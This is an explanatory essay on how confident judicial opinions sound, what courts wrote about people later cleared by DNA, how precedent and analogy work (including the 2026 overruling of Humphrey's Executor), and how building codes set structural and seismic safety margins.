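These rules govern what a court formally asserts, but judges also choose how confident to sound. Hinkle, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *A Positive Theory and Empirical Analysis of Strategic Word Choice*, tested whether that choice depends on who will review the opinion. They collected 1,527 opinions that federal district judges wrote from 1998 to 2001 on constitutional criminal procedure, discrimination and environmental law. They expected judges to hedge more when the reviewing court's politics differed from their own, because a hedged statement is harder to prove wrong.

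Each judge received a score from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), based on the politics of the president or senator behind the appointment. A judge's ideological distance was the gap between that score and the median score on the reviewing court. A program then counted hedges such as "generally" and "somewhat", hedging verbs such as "may" and "suggest", and intensifiers such as "clearly".

In the legal analysis sections of their opinions, judges in full agreement with the reviewing court used about 5.5 hedges per opinion, and the judges most distant from it used about 6.5. Hinkle and colleagues describe this as an increase of nearly 20%, but their model's coefficient of 0.12 implies about 13%, because a full unit of distance, the whole range on their graph, multiplies the expected count by e^0.12, or about 1.13. The same calculation gives about 12% for hedges and hedging verbs together.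 When they left out quotations from other sources, the effect on simple hedges shrank and was no longer statistically significant, but the effect on all hedging words together remained. Distance made no clear difference to hedging in the sections that set out the facts, which appellate courts review less strictly.

Intensifiers also became more common with distance, by about 26% per unit. So judges who expected an unfriendly review used more words of both doubt and certainty in the same kind of writing. Hinkle and colleagues suggest that these judges stress their strongest points to distract from weaker ones, but also allow that judges who expect close scrutiny may choose their words more accurately. The study cannot separate these motives. It covers only four years, too short to observe many judges writing for a friendly court and then a hostile one. Graduates of fourteen leading law schools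 also used about 9% more hedging words in their legal analysis, not much less than the effect of a full unit of distance.

Narrow grounds may serve the same purpose. In earlier research that Hinkle and colleagues review, judges at odds with the court above them tended to rest their decisions on facts or procedure. Such decisions are harder to reverse but influence fewer later cases. Boston (2020), in *Strategic Opinion Language on the US Courts of Appeals*, similarly found that courts of appeals wrote more complex opinions when they treated a Supreme Court precedent in a way that the current justices would dislike.

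Corley and Wedeking (2014), in *The (Dis)Advantage of Certainty*, studied how lower courts respond to confident wording in Supreme Court opinions. For 110 opinions from the 1976 to 1986 terms, they measured the share of words that came from a list of 83 certainty words, including "always", "never" and "must". The share ranged from 0.61% to 2.34%. They then examined 2,772 later decisions in which courts of appeals had interpreted those opinions. The legal publisher Shepard's had already classified each treatment as positive, neutral or negative, where "positive" meant that the later court had expressly relied on the opinion.

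Holding other factors at typical values, their model gave a 0.571 chance of positive treatment for the least certain wording and 0.716 for the most certain. Raising certainty one standard deviation above average, or roughly one extra certainty word per page, increased the chance from 0.634 to 0.662. The precedent's age mattered more, with a chance of 0.708 at fifteen years compared with 0.634 at the average age of eight.

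This measures compliance, which is no evidence that the Supreme Court was right, because lower courts must follow it even when they think it misguided. Firm wording may also not be the cause of the compliance. Justices may write more firmly when a question is easy, and lower courts may follow those rulings for the same reason. A word count also includes "must" as a sign of confidence even when a judge is only stating a legal duty.

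Corley and Wedeking warn that certainty would lose its value if it were constant, and they cite an experiment in which mock jurors found a confident witness more credible whether or not the testimony was consistent. If confident wording makes others comply, judges have a reason to sound sure even when their evidence is weak.

### What courts had said about people whom DNA cleared

DNA testing provides a check that doesn't depend on other judges' opinions. Garrett studied the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA testing cleared after conviction, from 1989 to 2007. Nearly all had been convicted of rape, murder or both. Eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 79% of them, and 16% had confessed falsely. For 133 of them, he found at least one written ruling that gave reasons. Most of these rulings came from state courts, which apply many of the same constitutional tests as federal courts.

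Before the DNA results came in, courts had reversed the convictions of 18 of the 133, or 14%, compared with the 1% or 2% that studies report for criminal review in general. To find out whether courts had sensed that these people were innocent, Garrett compared their cases with similar ones. He set aside the twelve death-penalty cases, which courts reverse unusually often, and matched each of the other 121 with a randomly chosen case from the same state that involved the same crimes and had a ruling in the same year, but no DNA testing.

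| What courts did | People whom DNA cleared | Matched cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the conviction (death-penalty cases excluded) | 9% | 10% |
| Ruled that an error was harmless | 32% | 26% |
| Agreed that a claim had merit but found the error harmless | 16% | 11% |
| Called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" | 10% | 8% |

Courts were no more likely to reverse the convictions of people who were certainly innocent than those of comparable prisoners, most of whom were presumably guilty. They were also no less likely to call the evidence against the innocent people overwhelming.

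Some of the rulings against innocent people were true as worded. Sixty of the 133 people argued that the trial evidence was too weak to convict them, and only one won a reversal that lasted. In rejecting the others' claims, the courts said only that a rational jury could have convicted, which may well have been true when the jury had heard a sincere but mistaken eyewitness.

DNA testing likewise disproved Larry Youngblood's conviction but not the legal rule the Supreme Court set in his case. He argued that the police had failed to preserve biological evidence properly, and in 1988 the Court ruled that losing such evidence violates the Constitution only if the police act in bad faith. Twelve years later, a laboratory used better technology to test the degraded samples, and the result cleared him. The Court had also refused thirty petitions from other people in Garrett's group. Refusing a petition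 doesn't decide its merits, so the Court made no claim about their guilt that DNA could contradict.

No standard of review, however, limits how strongly courts describe the evidence. Courts referred to the guilt of 67 of the 133, usually by describing how reliable the prosecution's case was, and for 13 they called the evidence overwhelming or used equivalent words. One of the 13 was Jeffrey Deskovic, who had falsely confessed to a rape and murder. In 1994 a New York appeals court described the evidence against him as his own statements, "corroborated" by findings such as those from the victim's autopsy. A confession that matches the autopsy is convincing only if the suspect could not have learned the details from the police. The judges' certainty may have come from how consistent the evidence was, as Kahneman and Klein would predict.

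### How much the word "overwhelming" conveyed

Garrett's figures cannot show how often courts are right when they call evidence of guilt overwhelming. He started with innocent people, so every such remark about them was bound to look wrong. To measure calibration, he would have needed to start with all the cases in which courts called the evidence overwhelming and find out how many of the defendants were guilty.

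Garrett cites D. Michael Risinger's estimate that between 3.3% and 5% of people convicted of capital rape-murder in the 1980s were innocent. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 such prisoners, or 5%, are innocent, and that courts call the evidence overwhelming for 10% of the innocent and 8% of the guilty. Courts would then use the word for 5 innocent prisoners and 76 guilty ones, so they would be right 94% of the time. But 95% of the whole group is guilty, so the word wouldn't help anyone tell the innocent from the guilty.

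The actual counts are too small to settle how strongly the word indicates guilt. It appeared in 13 of 133 cases and about 10 of 121, and a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the second rate to the first runs from well under half to nearly double. Courts might therefore use the word almost twice as often for the guilty, but the figures don't support the idea that they use it many times as often, as a reader would expect with such a strong word.

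Garrett also found 63 prisoners whose guilt DNA testing had confirmed. Courts had issued written rulings in 36 of their cases and called the evidence overwhelming in three of those, or 8%. He warns against comparing this group directly with the innocent one. The group is small, 15 of the 36 had been sentenced to death, and all had sought or undergone testing despite being guilty, some perhaps to delay an execution.

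Dissents are no better a signal in these data. At least one judge dissented in the cases of 25% of the innocent people and 33% of those whose guilt DNA confirmed, a difference probably explained by the larger share of death sentences in the second group. Some dissents look very good in hindsight, but anyone who picks them out after learning who was innocent will find some that were right. When North Carolina's highest court upheld Lesly Jean's rape conviction in 1984, Justice James Exum wrote in dissent that he thought the question of guilt was close. A federal court later reversed the conviction because the prosecution had concealed evidence about the victim's hypnosis, and DNA cleared Jean before a new trial. In Youngblood's case, Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in dissent that only the victim's testimony implicated Youngblood and that proper tests might have cleared him.

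### Which errors come to light

Case selection affects these results. DNA can clear someone only where biological traces survive, so the sample overrepresents rapes by strangers and provides little evidence about fraud, drug offences or most robberies.

The selection also makes appellate courts look worse than they are. If a court reversed an innocent person's conviction and the person then went free, nobody needed a DNA test, and the case never entered Garrett's group. Of the 18 people in the group whose convictions were reversed, 12 had new trials, and juries convicted all 12 again. Anyone acquitted at a new trial would have been missing from the sample, so these convictions don't show that retrials never help. The selection also affects the courts' remarks. Judges often reversed when they thought a case was weak, so the innocent people still in prison when DNA testing arrived were disproportionately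 those whose cases had looked strong.

Selection is only part of the explanation, because appeals are also poorly suited to finding factual mistakes. Of the 133 people, 29 argued that the police had used a suggestive procedure to get an eyewitness to identify them, and none won on that claim. None of the 133 brought a federal claim directly challenging the forensic evidence. An abstract in the Wrongful Convictions Blog's *Revising Harmless Error* (2012) notes that most jurisdictions fund lawyers for a direct appeal, which almost never concerns innocence, but not for the later proceedings in which a prisoner can argue it. Garrett therefore puts much of his hope in improving the evidence before trial, by recording interrogations and having identity parades run by officers who don't know which person is the suspect. Appellate judges depend on what the trial record contains, however carefully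 they phrase their rulings.

More recent counts include exonerations without DNA evidence. The National Registry of Exonerations, a project at three American universities, counted 147 exonerations in 2024 in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), according to MSUToday's *MSU professor's report reveals nearly 150 exonerations in 2024* (2025), and those people had lost an average of 13.5 years to wrongful imprisonment. A year later the registry had found eleven more from 2024. Its first count for 2025 was 97, the lowest in any annual report since the one for 2013, but it expects that number to rise too. Even if exonerations did fall, that would not show that courts were making fewer mistakes, because the number also depends on how many people are looking for old ones.

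The causes also differ. Forensic Magazine's *Report Records Nearly 150 Exonerations in 2024* lists perjury or false accusation in 72% of the 2024 cases, official misconduct in 71%, and mistaken identification in only 26%. In Garrett's study, eyewitnesses were wrong in 79% of cases. DNA is especially good at exposing a victim's honest mistake about a stranger, while other kinds of investigation are more likely to uncover lies and concealed evidence, so the lower figure does not show that witnesses became three times as reliable. A court system that learned only from its DNA cases would improve its identity parades but could pay too little attention to lying witnesses.

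## When does an earlier case support a conclusion about a new one?

Appellate judges must also consider earlier rulings. An earlier ruling is a precedent for a new case if the two cases are the same in every respect that matters to the legal question. The later court must then follow the ruling unless it has the power to overrule it. If the cases are only similar, the earlier ruling is an analogy, which the court can weigh against other considerations and reject.

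Some analogies are closer than others. Grant Lamond's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares tattooing with decorative branding. If the law lets people consent to a tattoo, a court has a strong reason to let them consent to a brand. Boxing is a weaker analogy for sadomasochism, although people deliberately hurt each other in both. How close an analogy is also depends on the question. A knife is like a gun if the question is about weapons, and like a teaspoon if it is about cutlery.

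A precedent settles a disputed question of law. Most rulings set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened. For example, if a court accepts that one suspect's confession was genuine, later courts don't have to accept another suspect's.

### What binds later courts

Only the holding of a ruling binds later courts. Judges also make remarks in passing, which later courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow. The holding can be hard to identify, because judges rarely state it in a single sentence, and even when they do, the exact wording doesn't bind anyone.

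In a British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court ruled that the manufacturer could be liable to her even though she had no contract with it. That ruling might cover only drinks, or anything people consume, or any product that could injure someone if its maker was careless. Later judges have to use the court's reasoning to work out which.

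In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without good cause. It reasoned that the FTC, which regulates business, did not exercise executive power. In a 1988 case about a different kind of official, the Court commented that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), this was a remark in passing. It undermined the reasoning of the 1935 ruling but left the holding in force, so lower courts had to keep following it.

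### How a later court can reach the opposite result

A court can also avoid following a precedent by distinguishing it, which means naming a relevant difference in the facts. In Lamond's main example, a trustee holds property for the benefit of another person, the beneficiary, but wrongly gives it away. The beneficiary sues the recipient to get it back. Suppose this happens first with a recipient named Ann and later with one named Beth. Unlike Ann, Beth has relied on the gift, for instance by using it as security for a loan.

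| Fact | Side it favours | Ann's case | Beth's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| She received trust property | Beneficiary | Yes | Yes |
| The transfer was a breach of trust | Beneficiary | Yes | Yes |
| She paid nothing for it | Beneficiary | Yes | Yes |
| The trustee had good title to it | Recipient | Yes | Yes |
| The trustee had the legal power to transfer it | Recipient | Yes | Yes |
| She acted in good faith | Recipient | Yes | Yes |
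| She relied on the gift to her disadvantage | Recipient | No | Yes |
| **Who gets the property** | | Beneficiary | Beth |

The court in Ann's case rests its ruling on the first three facts. Anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, and pays nothing for it, must give it back. All three facts are true of Beth as well, but the later court lets her keep the property because she relied on it. (The beneficiary can still claim its value from the trustee.)

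The later court has to respect two formal limits. Its ruling must keep the three facts from the earlier holding and add to them, and it must still support the result in the earlier case. The ruling for Beth meets both limits because it applies to people who received trust property in breach of trust, paid nothing and relied on the gift. Ann did not rely on hers, so she would still lose. The court could not have used Beth's good faith as the added fact, because Ann also acted in good faith and would have won under that ruling.

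Under these limits alone, a judge who disliked the ruling against Ann could avoid following it by pointing to almost any new fact, such as that Beth received land and Ann received jewellery. Lamond therefore adds that the later court must treat the earlier case as correctly decided and ask whether the new fact gives Beth a better argument against returning the property than Ann had. If land raises no special issues here, the judge must follow the precedent. Courts still have a lot of freedom, because even the lowest court can distinguish a ruling of the highest court, although it cannot overrule it.

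The other side can contest the distinction. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes how CATO, a computer model of legal argument, represents such exchanges. After one side cites a precedent, the opponent can cite a competing case that is at least as relevant. It can also point out that the new case lacks a helpful fact from the precedent or has an unhelpful one that the precedent lacked. The first side can then play down the difference by pointing to another fact that replaces the missing one or cancels the extra one. For example, the beneficiary might reply to Beth that her lender has agreed to release her from the loan at no cost.

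Lawyers usually treat the exception for people like Beth as having always been part of the law, even though the court in Ann's case never mentioned it, so they don't count the ruling against Ann as a mistake. This is reasonable for legal rules, because no judge can foresee every situation, but it would make a record of forecasts unreliable. If someone predicts that every unpaid recipient will lose and Beth wins, the prediction was wrong, even if the forecaster adds an exception afterwards.

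### Which reasons outweighed which

The two limits can look arbitrary, since it isn't obvious why a later court may improve an earlier rule only by narrowing it. The philosopher John Horty (2025) explains them by treating each precedent as a record that some reasons outweighed others, rather than as a rule. Under this account, which he calls the reason model, a later court may decide as it thinks best, provided that its decision doesn't contradict those records.

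The ruling against Ann adds this entry:

{trust property, breach of trust, no payment} > {good title, power to transfer, good faith}

The reasons on the left also outweigh any smaller selection from the right, such as good faith alone. The ruling for Beth adds another entry:

{reliance} > {trust property, breach of trust, no payment}

The two entries are consistent because reliance played no part in Ann's case and no earlier decision had weighed it against other reasons. If the court had given Beth's good faith as its only reason, however, the new entry would have ranked good faith above the beneficiary's three reasons, which contradicts the entry from Ann's case. The court may therefore rule for Beth, but not on the ground of good faith alone.

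Suppose a third recipient, Cara, relied on the gift but knew about the breach of trust. Neither earlier case involved a recipient who knew, so the court can rule either way. A fourth, Dora, also knew but did not rely on the gift. Her knowledge makes the beneficiary's case against her stronger than the case against Ann, and nothing makes it weaker, so the beneficiary must win.

In an earlier paper, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proved that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent. A court that narrows earlier rules within the two formal limits can reach exactly the decisions that keep the record of reasons consistent. The limits are less arbitrary than they look because they stop later courts from reversing an earlier court's comparison of reasons.

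Real case records contain contradictions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one plaintiff wins and a later one loses despite having more facts in favour and fewer against. A third case can then resemble both so closely that the plaintiff must win under one precedent and lose under the other. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) work out when the rank of the courts and the dates of their rulings can settle such conflicts. A judge can use rank and date to decide which precedent to follow, but not to decide which court had the better argument.

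The reason model also applies only after someone has done the hardest work, which is deciding what the relevant facts are and which side each one favours. In Ann's case, the relevant fact might be that she paid nothing, that she paid less than a reasonable price, or that she paid less than the best price available. All three descriptions are true of her, but they would lead to different results for a recipient who paid half the market price.

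### Evidence of the right answer, or an order to follow

A ruling can have theoretical or practical authority. It has theoretical authority if the way the court reached it gives good reason to think it is correct. That depends on who the judges were, how well the lawyers argued, and how much time and evidence the court had. A ruling has practical authority if later courts must follow it whether or not it is correct. Precedents in the United States and England have practical authority, and many also have theoretical authority.

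The FTC dispute shows that an earlier case can closely match a new one and still fail to predict its outcome. In 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without giving any of the causes the statute required. A trial judge ordered her reinstatement, and the government asked a federal appeals court to suspend the order. The appeals court refused, saying the government had "no likelihood of success" given a Supreme Court precedent about the same agency. The Supreme Court suspended the order anyway, and in June 2026 it ruled for the government, six to three.

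The appeals court's phrase "no likelihood of success" makes more sense as a description of the law it had to apply than as a forecast, because the court had no power to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. As a forecast, it was badly wrong, even though the Supreme Court had already suspended a similar order about another agency and said that the government was likely to win. Reading the phrase as a probability confuses practical authority with theoretical authority.

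A simple calculation shows how much a later court's agreement is worth. Suppose you are 80% sure that a court answered a yes-or-no question correctly, and a later court gives the same answer. If the later court had to follow the precedent in any case, its agreement tells you nothing, and you should still be 80% sure. If it was free to disagree, and such courts independently get 70% of these questions right, you should now be about 90% sure:

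(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90

Lamond considers several arguments for courts following earlier rulings even when those rulings are wrong. The best is that precedent makes rulings more predictable. Judges disagree and make mistakes, and people can plan their lives more easily if they know roughly what a court will do. Two other arguments are weaker. One is that courts should treat like cases alike, but fairness to a new litigant hardly requires a court to repeat an earlier mistake. The other is that people expect courts to follow precedent, but they are entitled to expect this only if courts have a good reason to do it.

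On some legal questions, a court can make an answer right by choosing it. When someone innocently buys stolen goods, both the buyer and the original owner have a good claim to them. Some legal systems favour the buyer and others favour the owner, and neither choice has to be a mistake. But a court can't make a factual claim true by ruling on it. Deciding that a confession is legally sufficient for a conviction, for example, doesn't make the confession true. An earlier decision supports a factual claim only if it has theoretical authority, meaning that it gives us reason to believe the claim. The claim is no more likely to be true because people have relied on it or because changing it would be disruptive.

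### Is legal analogy reasoning at all?

Some legal theorists think that even the theoretical support from an earlier case is an illusion unless a rule connects it to the new one. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin are the firmest critics of analogy that Stevens (2018) reviews in *Reasoning by Precedent*. They start from the fact that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. Stevens imagines a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes another for the same thing, and insists that this is consistent because one of the children is missing a tooth.

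The tooth is obviously irrelevant, but comparing the two children doesn't show why. Something else must determine which similarities count. If it is a rule, the rule decides the case and the comparison adds nothing. If it is only the judge's hunch, the earlier case doesn't support the decision.

Alexander and Sherwin would treat precedents as strict rules and stop courts from distinguishing them. They accept that this doesn't describe what judges do, but consider that a minor drawback because they think precedents can't constrain judges on any other account. Alexander has also criticised the idea that judges should look for a principle that fits all the earlier cases, because if some of those cases were wrongly decided, a principle that fits them must also be wrong.

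Defenders of analogy disagree about how to reply. Scott Brewer holds that a judge derives a rule from the earlier case and then checks whether the rule is justified. His account explains which similarities matter, but it makes the conclusion depend mostly on the rule, as Alexander and Sherwin would want. Lloyd Weinreb thinks that lawyers recognise important similarities from experience. Stevens objects that a judge's intuition could just as easily come from political views, bias or mood. Kahneman and Klein's work on intuition strengthens her objection, because judges rarely get clear feedback on whether a comparison was sound.

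Lamond argues more convincingly that the similarities that matter are the ones that explain why the earlier court ruled as it did. In English law, for example, a killer who lost self-control after provocation could be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. The same might apply to someone who killed under threat if the law on provocation was a concession to human weakness. But a person who kills under threat makes a decision and doesn't lose control, and the victim may have done nothing to bring it about. Both differences weaken the analogy, and a judge can identify them only by asking what the provocation rule was for.

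The sceptics are partly right, since an analogy is only as good as the explanation of the earlier result. For a factual claim, that explanation must identify what caused the result. An engineer who approves a new structural system because it resembles an older one needs to know why the older one held up and whether the same cause is present in the new one. The same is true of a developer who rates a new AI model by its predecessor.

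Stevens offers a more modest defence of analogy, arguing that judges will always have some discretion and that comparing two cases directly helps them notice the best arguments for following the precedent and possible grounds for distinguishing it. On this view, analogy is useful for finding arguments, even if something else has to show that they are good.

Experiments with real judges also cast doubt on whether precedents affect decisions as much as written opinions suggest. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges an appeal to decide. They varied whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant, as well as legally irrelevant personal details about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the personal details. It had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld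 the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent but never mentioned the personal details.

The same experiment gave the opposite result with law students. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that sympathy for the defendant was strongly associated with the decisions of 31 judges, while the law was not. Among 91 students from elite law schools, the law mattered and sympathy did not. A larger experiment, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), tested 299 judges from seven countries and could barely detect any effect of precedent.

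These results show that judges can write at length about an earlier case that had little influence on their decision, so a well-argued comparison in a written opinion is poor evidence of how the judge reached the conclusion. The results don't show that judges ignore binding precedents, because the precedent in the first experiment was deliberately weak and the one in the seven-country experiment came from a court of equal rank.

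### When courts overrule themselves

A court that wants to overrule its own precedent must think the precedent was wrong, and it usually needs a further reason. Chief Justice John Roberts made this point at his 2005 confirmation hearing (Washington Monthly, 2026). In a 2020 opinion, he listed some of the relevant factors, including how well a precedent fits later factual and legal developments.

Roberts also wrote the majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority considered how well reasoned the earlier decision was, how consistent it was with other cases, how workable its rule was, and how much people had relied on it. It added that following precedent is not an "inexorable command" and matters least in constitutional cases, where only the Court can easily correct its own mistakes.

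The majority decided that all four factors counted against the precedent. It thought the 1935 Court had avoided the word "executive" by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". The Court had applied the precedent only once since, in 1958, and had refused to extend it in 2010 and 2020. Some lower-court judges thought it protected every agency run by a group of commissioners, while others limited it to agencies just like the FTC of 1935. Congress had relied on the precedent when it set up independent agencies, but the majority did not accept this reliance as a legitimate interest.

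The Court largely created the inconsistency itself, which weakens the argument from consistency. It had narrowed the precedent case by case and then cited the narrowing as a reason to discard it. The three dissenting justices also disputed the history, arguing that the 1988 ruling had applied and expanded *Humphrey's Executor*. They warned that the decision would unsettle more than a century of law and practice. *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, similarly argues that the Court gave little or no weight to precedent.

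On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. The dissenters questioned, in effect, whether that history was a relevant difference. They asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt, and how closely the bank must resemble its historical predecessors to stay exempt.

Of the majority's four factors, the quality of the reasoning bears most directly on whether the earlier ruling was right. Workability and reliance mainly concern the practical effects of keeping or changing the precedent. A court can therefore keep a ruling for decades after losing confidence in it, so a precedent's age is weak evidence that it is correct. *Humphrey's Executor* lasted 91 years, the last 38 of them after the Court had cast doubt on its description of the FTC.

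## How do building codes set a margin for something never tested to collapse?

Structural engineers also rely on earlier cases, but they turn them into numbers that other engineers can use. They have little choice, because nobody can build a hospital just to knock it down. The engineer Bruce Ellingwood explains in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* that his field depends more on calculation and less on testing than other kinds of engineering, because most structures are large and one of a kind. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

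Building codes require a margin between the load a structure is expected to withstand and the load it is expected to face. Someone has to decide how large that margin must be to cover weak materials, heavy loads and mistakes in the calculations.

### Why one safety factor was not enough

Until the 1960s, engineers mostly used a single factor of safety. If the rules limited the stress in a steel beam to 60% of the stress at which steel starts to deform permanently, the factor was 5/3. Such factors generally fell over the twentieth century. Ellingwood calls the 5/3 figure a value judgement based on experience, and says nobody knew the risk of failure behind it. He thinks using a single factor works well as long as building methods change slowly enough for engineers to learn from their mistakes.

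A single safety factor doesn't make all structures equally safe. Engineers can calculate a roof's own weight much more accurately than the weight of the heaviest snow it will ever carry. If they design a heavy concrete roof and a light roof for the same snow, with the same factor, the heavy roof is less likely to fail because its own weight makes up more of its total load.

The problem is worse when one load counteracts another. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (1980), a report from the US National Bureau of Standards, gives the example of a structure whose weight presses down while the wind pushes it sideways, toward tipping over. On the windward side, the weight causes 400 pounds per square inch of compression and the wind causes 500 of tension, leaving 100 of tension. The material can bear 200, so the factor of safety appears to be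 two. But if the wind load is only 20% higher than expected, the tension doubles to 200 and the structure is at its limit. Engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

Ellingwood and three colleagues wrote the 1980 report for the Bureau, as NIST was then called. They recommended a separate factor for each source of uncertainty:

φR ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + …

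*R* is the calculated strength of a part, such as a beam, and each *Q* is the effect of one load on it. The resistance factor φ, normally below 1, reduces the strength, and the load factors γ, mostly above 1, increase the loads. The part is acceptable if its reduced strength at least equals the increased loads.

For a floor, the main rule is φR ≥ 1.2D + 1.6L, where *R* is the calculated strength, *φ* is the resistance factor, *D* is the dead load (the weight of the building itself) and *L* is the live load (people and furniture). If a beam carries 100 units of dead load and 50 of live load, the loads total 200 after multiplying by their factors. With a resistance factor of 0.9, the beam needs a calculated strength of at least about 222. The live load has the larger factor because it is harder to predict.

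When engineers add an earthquake, the rule has them include only half the live load, since a floor is unlikely to be fully loaded when the earthquake strikes. When the building's weight helps to hold it down, they may count only 90% of the weight but must count 130% of the wind. In the tipping example, this gives 650 of tension and 360 of compression. The net tension is 290, above the limit of 200, so the engineer would have to change the design.

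### The reliability index

Designers only look up these factors and never need to calculate a probability. The people who write the standards choose the factors using the reliability index, β. In its simplest form, the index is the average gap between strength and load, divided by the standard deviation of that gap:

β = (average R − average Q) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

σ_R and σ_Q are the standard deviations of the strength and the load. If the strength and the load are independent and each follows a normal (bell) curve, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a normal curve more than β standard deviations below its average.

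The Bureau's report works through the example of a steel beam with an average bending strength of 2,052 units, a standard deviation of about 229 and a known load of 1,140. The simple formula gives an index of 3.97, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 28,000.

A more advanced method finds the most likely combination of weak steel and undersized beam that would cause failure, and it can account for the shape of each distribution. In the example, the steel's strength follows a lognormal curve, on which very low values are rarer than on a bell curve with the same average and spread. The index rises to 5.14, a failure probability of about 1 in 7 million, even though the beam, the load, the averages and the spreads are unchanged. Most of the difference comes from the assumption about how often steel is extremely weak, which a few hundred strength tests could hardly check.

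The Bureau therefore calls such a figure a "notional" probability when the true distributions are unknown. Engineers can use it to compare two designs if they calculate it the same way for both, but they shouldn't read it as the share of beams that will fail.

### Targets taken from accepted designs

Ellingwood and his colleagues decided how high the index should be by looking at the standards already in use, rather than at what risk the public would accept. They calculated the index for many kinds of beams, columns, walls and other parts that met the standards of 1979, and took typical values as their targets. They then chose load factors that would produce roughly the same values in new designs.

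| Loads acting together | Target index | Notional chance of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dead load with live load or snow | 3.0 | 0.13%, or 1 in 740 |
| Combinations with wind | 2.5 | 0.6%, or 1 in 160 |
| Combinations with earthquake | 1.75 | 4%, or 1 in 25 |

The last column uses the bell-curve conversion. "Failure" here means that one part reaches its limit, which need not bring the building down.

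Engineers call this procedure calibration, but forecasters use the word differently. Forecasters are calibrated when their probabilities match how often events happen, whereas the engineers adjusted the new rules to match old designs. If those designs were riskier than anyone realised, the new rules would reproduce that risk.

Starting from existing practice made sense because the old designs had presumably performed well, and a committee that invented a target would have had even less evidence to use. But past performance is much better evidence for some loads than for others. Floors carry people and furniture every day in millions of buildings, so engineers would notice if ordinary loads often made them collapse. Few of those buildings have been through a severe earthquake. The earthquake target was therefore based on the weakest evidence, and it was also the lowest of the three.

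The Bureau's report acknowledges the gap and gives the profession four options. Engineers could show that their simplified calculations for wind and earthquakes underestimate how safe buildings are, or that buildings are safer than necessary under ordinary loads. They could also justify the lower safety for wind and earthquakes, or raise it. Ellingwood and his colleagues saw arguments for and against all four options, so they left the choice to a wider debate and kept the gap in their factors in the meantime.

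The new load rules entered the national standard in 1982 and remained essentially unchanged for the rest of the century. Ellingwood, who led the original work, later wrote that they had "stood the test of time". For earthquakes, their survival mostly shows that engineers kept accepting them.

### Approving a new system because it resembles an old one

The earthquake load in these rules depends on another judgement. Making every building strong enough to get through a severe earthquake undamaged would be very expensive, so codes allow parts of a building to yield. A steel frame can bend permanently in many places and absorb a great deal of energy without falling down, so engineers design it for a fraction of the force it would experience if it stayed undamaged.

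The response modification coefficient, or *R* factor, sets that fraction. (This *R* is unrelated to the *R* that stands for strength.) If a system has an *R* factor of 8, engineers design it for one eighth of the full force. If the right value is 4, they have designed it for half the force they should have used.

An engineering report introduced *R* factors in 1978, and a model building code adopted them ten years later. The values came largely from judgement and from qualitative comparisons with systems already in use, according to the *ATC-63 Project Overview* from the Applied Technology Council, a non-profit that develops engineering guidance. If a new kind of wall seemed about as good as an approved one, a committee could give it a similar factor.

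Comparing a new structural system with approved ones can mislead. Two walls with the same strength and a similar appearance can differ greatly in how far they bend before they break. Many of the approved systems had also seldom experienced the shaking they were designed to withstand, so a committee was often comparing one untested claim with another.

Every update of the building codes added new earthquake-resisting systems, and the Applied Technology Council says that uncertainty about how new buildings would perform in an earthquake kept growing. The organisations that evaluate building products and revise the codes asked for a way to measure that performance. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the work. The council's resulting report, *FEMA P-695, Quantification of Building Seismic Performance Factors* (2009), gives a method for assessing new systems before they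 enter a code.

### Shaking a model until it collapses

The developers of a new system first write its design rules and state which buildings may use it. They then choose a trial *R* factor and use it to design a set of model buildings, called archetypes, that cover the range of permitted buildings. Each archetype is a typical building, simplified but detailed enough to show how the system could fail.

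Next, they build computer models of the archetypes, based on laboratory tests of the parts. The models must represent damage, including parts that weaken as they bend back and forth. If a model can't simulate some type of failure, the engineers check for it separately and count it as a collapse.

The engineers then subject each model to a standard set of ground motions recorded in large earthquakes. They increase the strength of the shaking step by step until half of the records make the model collapse. That level is the median collapse intensity. They divide it by the intensity of the maximum considered earthquake, the very rare and severe shaking that US codes use as a reference, to get the collapse margin ratio. (Designers work with a lower level of shaking, so dividing by that would make the margin look bigger.)

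Suppose the reference shaking at a site is 1.5 g (1.5 times the acceleration due to gravity) and half of the records cause collapse at 2.4 g. The collapse margin ratio is then 2.4/1.5, or 1.6.

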